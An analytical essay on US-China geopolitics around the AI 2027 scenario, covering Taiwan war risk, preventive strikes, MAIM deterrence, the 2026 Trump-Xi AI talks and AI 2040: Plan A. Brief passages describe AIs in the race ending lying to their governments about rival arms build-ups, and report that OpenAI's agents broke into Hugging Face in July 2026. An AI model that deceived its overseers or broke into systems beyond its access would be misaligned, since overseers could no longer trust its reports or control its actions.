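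Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, thinks AI has little to do with the danger to Taiwan. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, published in February 2025, weeks before AI 2027 appeared, he said he thought politics in China, politics in Taiwan, and whether the United States and Japan seemed willing to fight mattered "orders of magnitude" more to Beijing than TSMC. He still held this view in December 2025, according to the description of his interview with Effron (2025), *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*.

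Horowitz agreed with him. He is very worried about a war over Taiwan, but said that starting one over chip factories would be almost unprecedented. Such a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people and bring in the United States, and China has other ways of getting chips. Both men were answering the general theory. Their view would make the hawks of August 2027 unusual, but the scenario doesn't contradict it, because the hawks don't get their way.

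Other readers complain that AI 2027 gives Taiwan too little weight. One, commenting on AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, was surprised that the team had left out a Chinese invasion in 2025 or 2026, which would have upset every other forecast. No invasion had happened by early December 2026, but the general complaint still applies.

The forum post on Taiwan war timelines argues that AI forecasters nearly always assume a war over Taiwan would be about AI, and that in AI 2027 China considers one only in response to the American lead in compute. The post's author, who does not claim to be a China expert, thinks Xi might attack for other reasons before he takes AGI seriously. When the post appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

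If the chance of war is anywhere near one in five, estimates of how soon AGI will come should account for it. Leaving it out is less of a fault in a story. AI 2027 follows one path that it presents as likely, and a war with a 20% chance of happening is still more likely not to happen. The post makes a fair request, though, that forecasters say when they have left out such shocks and estimate how likely they are.

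It also argues that war matters more the later AGI arrives, because there is more time for one to start. Kokotajlo objected to its description of his team as now expecting rapid AI progress only in the 2030s. The author apologised and changed the text to say that some of the forecasters expected this.

An early war could change the scenario's events as well as their timing. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can be careful without risking its lead because the president merges the leading American projects. A commenter under the post pointed out that a war might lead the government to merge the companies years earlier. OpenBrain would then have no rivals' chips left to take over when it discovered that its AI was misaligned, so slowing down would put its lead at risk.

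*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan alongside those over Ukraine and Iran. A commenter there asked the AI 2027 team for a compute forecast in which the United States loses Taiwan's chips and China catches up. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* tries to revise the scenario's numbers for such a case. The result would depend mostly on how fast China could expand its own chip production, and Epoch AI's work on Huawei suggests that China would not catch up until the 2030s.

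### Bombing data centres

In AI 2027, the White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort to protect its existing lead. Before attacking, it would seize American competitors' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The Chinese hawks talk about Taiwan rather than bombing OpenBrain.

Countries that are ahead have also considered attacking, although the usual worry is that the losing side will attack because it has nothing to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

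China's national project makes the American plan more tempting. By August 2027 more than half of DeepCent's compute is at Tianwan, so a single successful attack could destroy most of what China has, whereas OpenBrain's chips are spread over many sites. The air gap at Tianwan protects the chips from hackers, but having so many in one place leaves them more exposed to missiles.

The site also makes an attack far more dangerous. Tianwan is a working nuclear power station on the densely populated coast of Jiangsu province. A missile that missed the data centre could hit a reactor, and an attack on the zone's power supply would be an attack on a nuclear plant. Beijing might regard either as close to a nuclear strike. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this, though it would be the first problem for Pentagon planners.

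Horowitz says that a surprise attack to stop a rival reaching AGI makes sense only on three assumptions:

- AGI is a finish line, so that the first country to cross it makes a sudden leap in power.
- Coming second is worthless, because the leap cancels out everything the loser has.
- The attacker can see the rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when.

He doubts all three. In his view, a leader would act only if almost certain that the rival was about to win and would also cancel out the loser's nuclear deterrent. A leader with any doubt would do better to try to catch up than to attack a nuclear power. Schneider agrees about the first and third, and cites DeepSeek as a sign of how quickly a follower can catch up.

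AI 2027 comes closer to meeting Horowitz's assumptions than the real world does. Its AI race has no finish line, but progress is so fast that a lead of a few months might be decisive. Its defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Experts still disagree about that, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors.

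AI 2027 is weakest on what each government knows about the other. Both sides lose their last spies by the end of August 2027, so each would be deciding whether to bomb the other with less information than it had in the spring. That should make a careful leader hesitate, but it might make a frightened one assume the worst.

Horowitz's strongest historical point, that countries almost never start wars out of the blue, applies less well to the scenario. By August 2027 the two governments have been through a theft, six months of cyberattacks and a military build-up around Taiwan. Horowitz explicitly distinguished a surprise attack from one in a crisis that was already escalating.

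Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would push a state towards a preventive attack. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discussed a later version of their work for RAND and summed up the answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because explaining to leaders how much AI could change may make them more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy.

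Schneider suggested a milder future than a bombing campaign, similar to the conflict between Israel and Iran in the 2000s and 2010s, which involved assassinations and hacking but no open war. Horowitz agreed that China could become "a lot more unpleasant", though he thought it would hesitate to harm American researchers, because being caught could start the war it was trying to avoid. If the two countries do fight over AI, covert attacks of this kind seem likelier than missile strikes.

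### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A month before AI 2027 appeared, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They conclude that rivals will disable the project before it is finished, and that no country will dare to race because each knows this. They think the major powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. A company could bury one underground, but they estimate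 that building it would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. The events of AI 2027 fit onto it fairly well:

| Step on the ladder | Examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Events in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages and devices | Chinese spies inside OpenBrain for years |
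| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training runs | The theft of Agent-2, then hidden bugs on both sides |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code | Both sides' more blatant attacks later in 2027 |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants | The Pentagon's plan |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | Chinese hawks' calls for action against Taiwan |

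Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cheaper methods should work. To keep the system stable, they want governments to tell each other what response each step would provoke, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

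AI 2027 is a useful test of MAIM, because its China has every motive that MAIM assumes and deterrence still fails. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by at most 5%, far too little to stop it. Deterrence works only if sabotage is much more effective than Dean expects. He could easily be wrong, since he has little evidence and probably doesn't account for what a well-placed insider could do. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how long an attack would delay a project.

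### The objections to MAIM

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such a system would need. Each country must announce clearly which AI activities would provoke an attack, and its rivals must be able to see whether anyone has crossed the line. Each country must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. In AI 2027, neither government announces such a line, and both lose sight of the other's project during 2027.

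MAIM requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, who might steal a dangerous model, but weak enough for rival states to spy and do damage. That corresponds to level 3 on RAND's scale, and perhaps part of level 4. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain moves from level 3 to level 5 during 2027, and DeepCent reaches level 5 slightly sooner. The conditions for MAIM would therefore last about a year, ending as each side protected itself from theft.

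*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and two countries would rely on threatening to bomb each other to enforce limits on AI. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the better defences that Dean expects by 2028 would create this situation without either government wanting it. A ban on fortifying data centres could prevent it in principle, but would also leave companies' most valuable models open to theft.

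Wright, who discussed the proposal with Hendrycks, objects that its rules are much vaguer than those of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is much easier to recognise than a training run that has become a bid for dominance or an export control that amounts to an attack. He suspects that China finds American chip controls more threatening than Washington realises, and that governments often misjudge each other in this way. All three of MAIM's proponents support chip controls, so Beijing could see those controls as the kind of provocation that MAIM is meant to deter.

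Some critics would drop the threats altogether. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* for RAND, focus on resilience and want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. They would make the US AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

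Unlike MAIM, resilience does not depend on knowing what a rival is thinking. More chip factories outside Taiwan, for instance, would weaken the case for attacking the island whether or not Beijing believed in superintelligence. But resilience takes time to build, and in the scenario the United States would still depend on Taiwan for chips throughout 2027. Better defences would also do little to reassure Chinese leaders who expected to face superintelligence within months.

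## Negotiation and the charge that the scenario feeds the race

In AI 2027, Chinese diplomats raise the idea of an AI arms control treaty with their American counterparts in August 2027, and American officials ignore them. The real governments began talking earlier and on friendlier terms. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and human involvement in military decisions. But these agreements do not limit what either country may build. Trump rejected limits for much the same reason as the American officials in the scenario, who do not want to give up a lead.

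Some critics argue that AI 2027 encourages racing, because a story in which China steals an American model and trails by only two months gives American leaders a reason never to slow down. They are partly right about how the story reads, but there is little evidence that it has changed anyone's policy.

### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the talks planned for September 2026 would be the first under the Trump administration.

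The groundwork came in May, when Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. In AI 2027, the country that thinks it is losing also asks for talks, but that country is China.

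Xi visited Washington for three days in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the much-better-than-human AI in the scenario. The White House said China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it an "AI Dialogue".

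The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

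The third meeting took place on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

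Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the agreements would change in the story

The scenario's American officials turn China down because they think they are winning. Trump took a similar position in the autumn of 2026, less than a year before the officials do in the scenario, and in much better circumstances for a deal. In the scenario, relations have already broken down by August 2027. In Shenzhen, by contrast, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes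 linger* (Ng, 2026).

The incident channel would be useful after an accident that crossed a border. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have mistaken it for a state attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. The channel would probably help less with the central problem in AI 2027, where OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is misaligned. To report that, the Americans would have to tell their rival that they might be about to lose control of the model or stop developing it.

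The agreement on military decisions would not have prevented the disaster in the race ending. In that ending, people on both sides still approve the arms build-up, but their AIs have lied to them about what the other country is building. To detect the lies, each government would need its own evidence about the other's projects, such as reports from human inspectors. The 2026 agreements do not provide for any such evidence.

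Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a reason to expect little further cooperation soon. She said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said that AI matters for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). She was not discussing AI 2027, but the diplomats in the scenario face the same difficulty.

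### Vance's answer and SE Gyges's charge

The critic SE Gyges argues that AI 2027 works as a recommendation whatever its authors intended. Gyges says most readers take it as a warning about competition with China and miss its warning about unsafe AI.

The main evidence is Vice President JD Vance's interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, in which Vance said he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges concludes that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely.

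Gyges gives two reasons for the failure. First, the rewriting that made the scenario entertaining also filled it with thriller material, including spies, theft and a rival close behind. Second, China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one turns out well in the slowdown ending, so a reader could conclude that making AI safe and making sure America wins are the same task.

AI 2027's defence against this charge is that it is a forecast. In a footnote, it acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but denies doing so and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Kokotajlo repeated the distinction on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026.

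This reply addresses an accusation of bad faith, but Gyges's claim is about the scenario's effects. A forecast can encourage a race even if the forecaster opposes one, just as a sincere prediction of a bank run can cause the run.

Another reader gave a better reply, that Gyges had been uncharitable to Vance. The reader argued that American policymakers had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so the surprising part of the interview was that Vance did not dismiss a pause. The history supports this, since American controls on chip sales to China began in 2022, well before AI 2027 appeared. An interview given after Vance read the scenario also can't show that the scenario changed his mind, because it doesn't show what he would have said before.

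Vance's worry is the same argument that OpenBrain's leaders make for continuing with Agent-4, a decision that kills nearly everyone in the race ending. Either he thought the danger from China was greater, or the scenario's main warning had not persuaded him. Both possibilities are discouraging for authors who wanted to make leaders more willing to slow down.

Gyges's point about the plot is also largely correct. Humanity survives only in the ending where the president chooses "We win, they lose" and the United States dominates a world government. AI 2027 has no ending in which the two countries agree to slow down and the agreement works. The story doesn't present American AI as safe by default, though, since an American project destroys America in the race ending.

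The events of 2026 do not suggest that the race story left leaders unable to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, saying that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. These were companies' decisions, and the available evidence does not show that the scenario or its critics prompted them. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

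### Tighter chip controls and a treaty

The charge has more force against *Why America Wins*, in which AI Futures Project addressed readers who cared more about the race than about misalignment. It argued that a government that understood the stakes would make enforcing the chip controls its top priority, above Ukraine, Israel, immigration and even national defence. It added that small differences in enforcement could determine whether the result was "total American domination of the future" or total Chinese domination.

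In the same passage, the team said it "would be happiest" if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on an international framework. It said that if the administration wanted to be friendly to China, it should use the goodwill to negotiate a treaty on AI development, and if it wanted to "play hardball", it should do so properly.

These positions are compatible. A bigger lead makes a pause less frightening, because the leading country can slow down without falling behind. Controls also give American negotiators something to offer. One way to enforce the controls is a register of AI chips with random inspections, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had recommended spending $12 million on one. A treaty that limited how many chips a project could use would need much the same system.

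But the scenario illustrates the main problem with combining them. In the race ending, China makes its most generous offer in November 2027, when it is furthest behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop while they are winning. A growing American lead makes China more interested in a treaty and the United States less interested. Chip scarcity also helps push China to steal the model weights, which destroys much of the trust a treaty would need.

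Export controls also create a more practical obstacle, because they have produced a black market in chips, whose size is very uncertain. To check a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips, and Beijing would have to admit to having them. Stricter enforcement would keep the hidden stock from growing, but it could not account for the chips already in China.

November 2026 was a small test of whether the two policies can coexist. The new limits on Chinese companies renting chips abroad took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met, but the meeting went ahead and produced the agreement on military decisions. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The controls did not prevent this modest agreement, but a treaty limiting AI development would directly affect the competition, so it could not be kept separate in the same way. CNA's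 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new chip curbs as one of several threats to the détente.

On balance, the team's policy makes sense if the government uses the lead to negotiate. *Why America Wins* gives little reason to expect that, and its talk of total domination would encourage an official who wanted the lead for its own sake. In this respect, Gyges's charge fits the essay better than it fits the scenario.

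### Nine responses in Chinese

AI 2027 could also feed the race by alarming China. If Chinese leaders read it as a statement of American intentions, they might conclude that the United States plans to outrun China and then bring down its government, as happens in the slowdown ending.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* gives some evidence of how the scenario reached Chinese readers. Its researchers searched news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, concentrating on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after publication. Many of the nine responses they analysed left out DeepCent, the espionage and the race with America, and presented AI 2027 as a forecast about technology.

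| Response | What it did with the China plot | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|
| Article on Sina Finance and The Paper | Removed China from the timeline | Unknown |
| Discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Argued about it openly | 155,480 views |
| Video summary on Bilibili, a video site | Kept most of it but skipped the protests against the Party | 105 views |
| Subtitled interview on Bilibili | Ended before the part about the race | 844 views |
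| Weibo post | Mentioned the race briefly | Not reported |
| Liu Wei's blog | Covered the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal | Not reported |
| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | Covered the theft and Taiwan, as "science fiction" | 24 views |
| Tencent News post | Dropped the companies and the rivalry | One like, one comment |
| Post on the site Yumiok | Did not mention China | Not reported |

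Four of the nine left out nearly all of the China plot, and another four discussed it at some length. The largest audience the researchers could measure was on Zhihu, where people had apparently read the English original. The article in Sina Finance and The Paper may have reached more people, but nobody outside those companies knows how many.

The Zhihu discussion is the best evidence of how Chinese readers reacted to the full story, and many of them disliked it. A common complaint was that the scenario was biased against China. One commenter, who claimed that 28% of OpenAI's people were Chinese immigrants, asked why its former staff hated China. Others called the scenario semi-science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Some answered that China should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States, the reaction Gyges's argument would predict. But these were anonymous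 forum users, and their comments are not evidence of what China's leadership thinks.

The researchers also proposed treating censorship as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes AGI. The AI 2027 website was accessible in China without special software, even though it describes a democratic revolution there. The researchers thought Chinese writers had probably censored themselves. If the authorities began to block such forecasts consistently, or issued an approved line on AGI, that might mean they had started to treat AGI as a national security matter.

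The researchers' own explanation weakens this clever idea. They say Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and most of these posts had tiny audiences, so the website might have stayed open whatever the Politburo thought about AGI. Several of the nine responses also gave the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. The sample therefore contains fewer than nine independent decisions about what to leave out.

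### The plan in AI 2040

On 9 July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in the same style as *AI 2027*. Unlike in *AI 2027*, the team recommends what the governments in the scenario do, calling it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the governments' intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The story begins with modest American reforms, including a transparency law in 2027. By 2028 AI spending is so large that AI dominates the presidential election. The first of several choices the candidates debate is whether to let AI improve itself and put it in charge of more and more, faster than China does. A candidate who says no can seek a deal with China instead. The story doesn't name the winner and assumes that the new president does what its authors recommend.

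Rodriguez and Cox describe the resulting deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI research done by AI speeds itself up. Development continues, but slowly and in several companies and countries. The two governments use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, and they keep the arrangement reversible. The deal depends heavily on each country seeing enough of the other's research to know that it is keeping its word. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who helped with the writing but is not a co-author this time, calls the joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of the plan.

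AI 2040 supplies the ending that AI 2027 lacked. It also reflects Kokotajlo's ranking of the dangers. He told Lawfare that loss of control came first, concentration of power second and a third world war third. He warned that China and Russia might fear an American company's superintelligence because it could undermine their governments. This is a more sympathetic account of Beijing's position than most readers found in AI 2027.

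The timetable is the plan's most obvious weakness. The president who makes the deal takes office in January 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence before 2030, and if it came on AI 2027's schedule, the deal would be more than a year too late. He said that 2030 was the central estimate of Larsen, who led the project, and that the team wanted its scenarios to cover different dates.

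### Whether Beijing would agree and comply

American hawks doubt that China would keep its side of a slowdown, as Vance did when he asked whether it would pause. The team answers that verification should make it unnecessary to trust China. But verification depends on good inspections, which would be hard to carry out because smuggled chips go uncounted. One forum critic also worried that the plan seems to discount the chance of a small lab finding a way to superintelligence that needs far less computing power. Inspectors watching the big data centres would miss such a lab in either country.

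The opposite doubt is that Beijing may see no need for the deal. China's leaders have shown little sign of expecting AGI soon, so a treaty to prevent an intelligence explosion might look to them like an American attempt to keep China in second place. The commentary that Asia Times reported supports this doubt, since it described the American request for talks as a sign of fear and predicted more chip curbs. But a government that mainly wants AI in its factories and schools would give up little by promising not to automate AI research, so it might sign if the United States eased its chip controls in return.

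Xi's public statements make an agreement look easier than it would be. He has repeatedly called for cooperation and human control of AI, but he gives up nothing by saying so while Trump refuses binding rules. An American offer of inspections in both countries would be a much better test, because Xi would have to choose between the cooperation he says he wants and keeping China's chips and labs secret.

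The plan would have another problem even if Beijing signed. The same forum critic understands the authors to expect the treaty to collapse eventually and the race to resume. The treaty's value would depend on how much safety research the two countries had finished by then, and a few years of compliance could still be worth a great deal.

Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the deal with China, because he thinks serious American regulation should come first. He disagrees with hawks who say the United States can't restrain its companies until China does the same. In his view, many Americans want rules whatever China does, and China is more likely to join a system that the United States has already imposed on itself.
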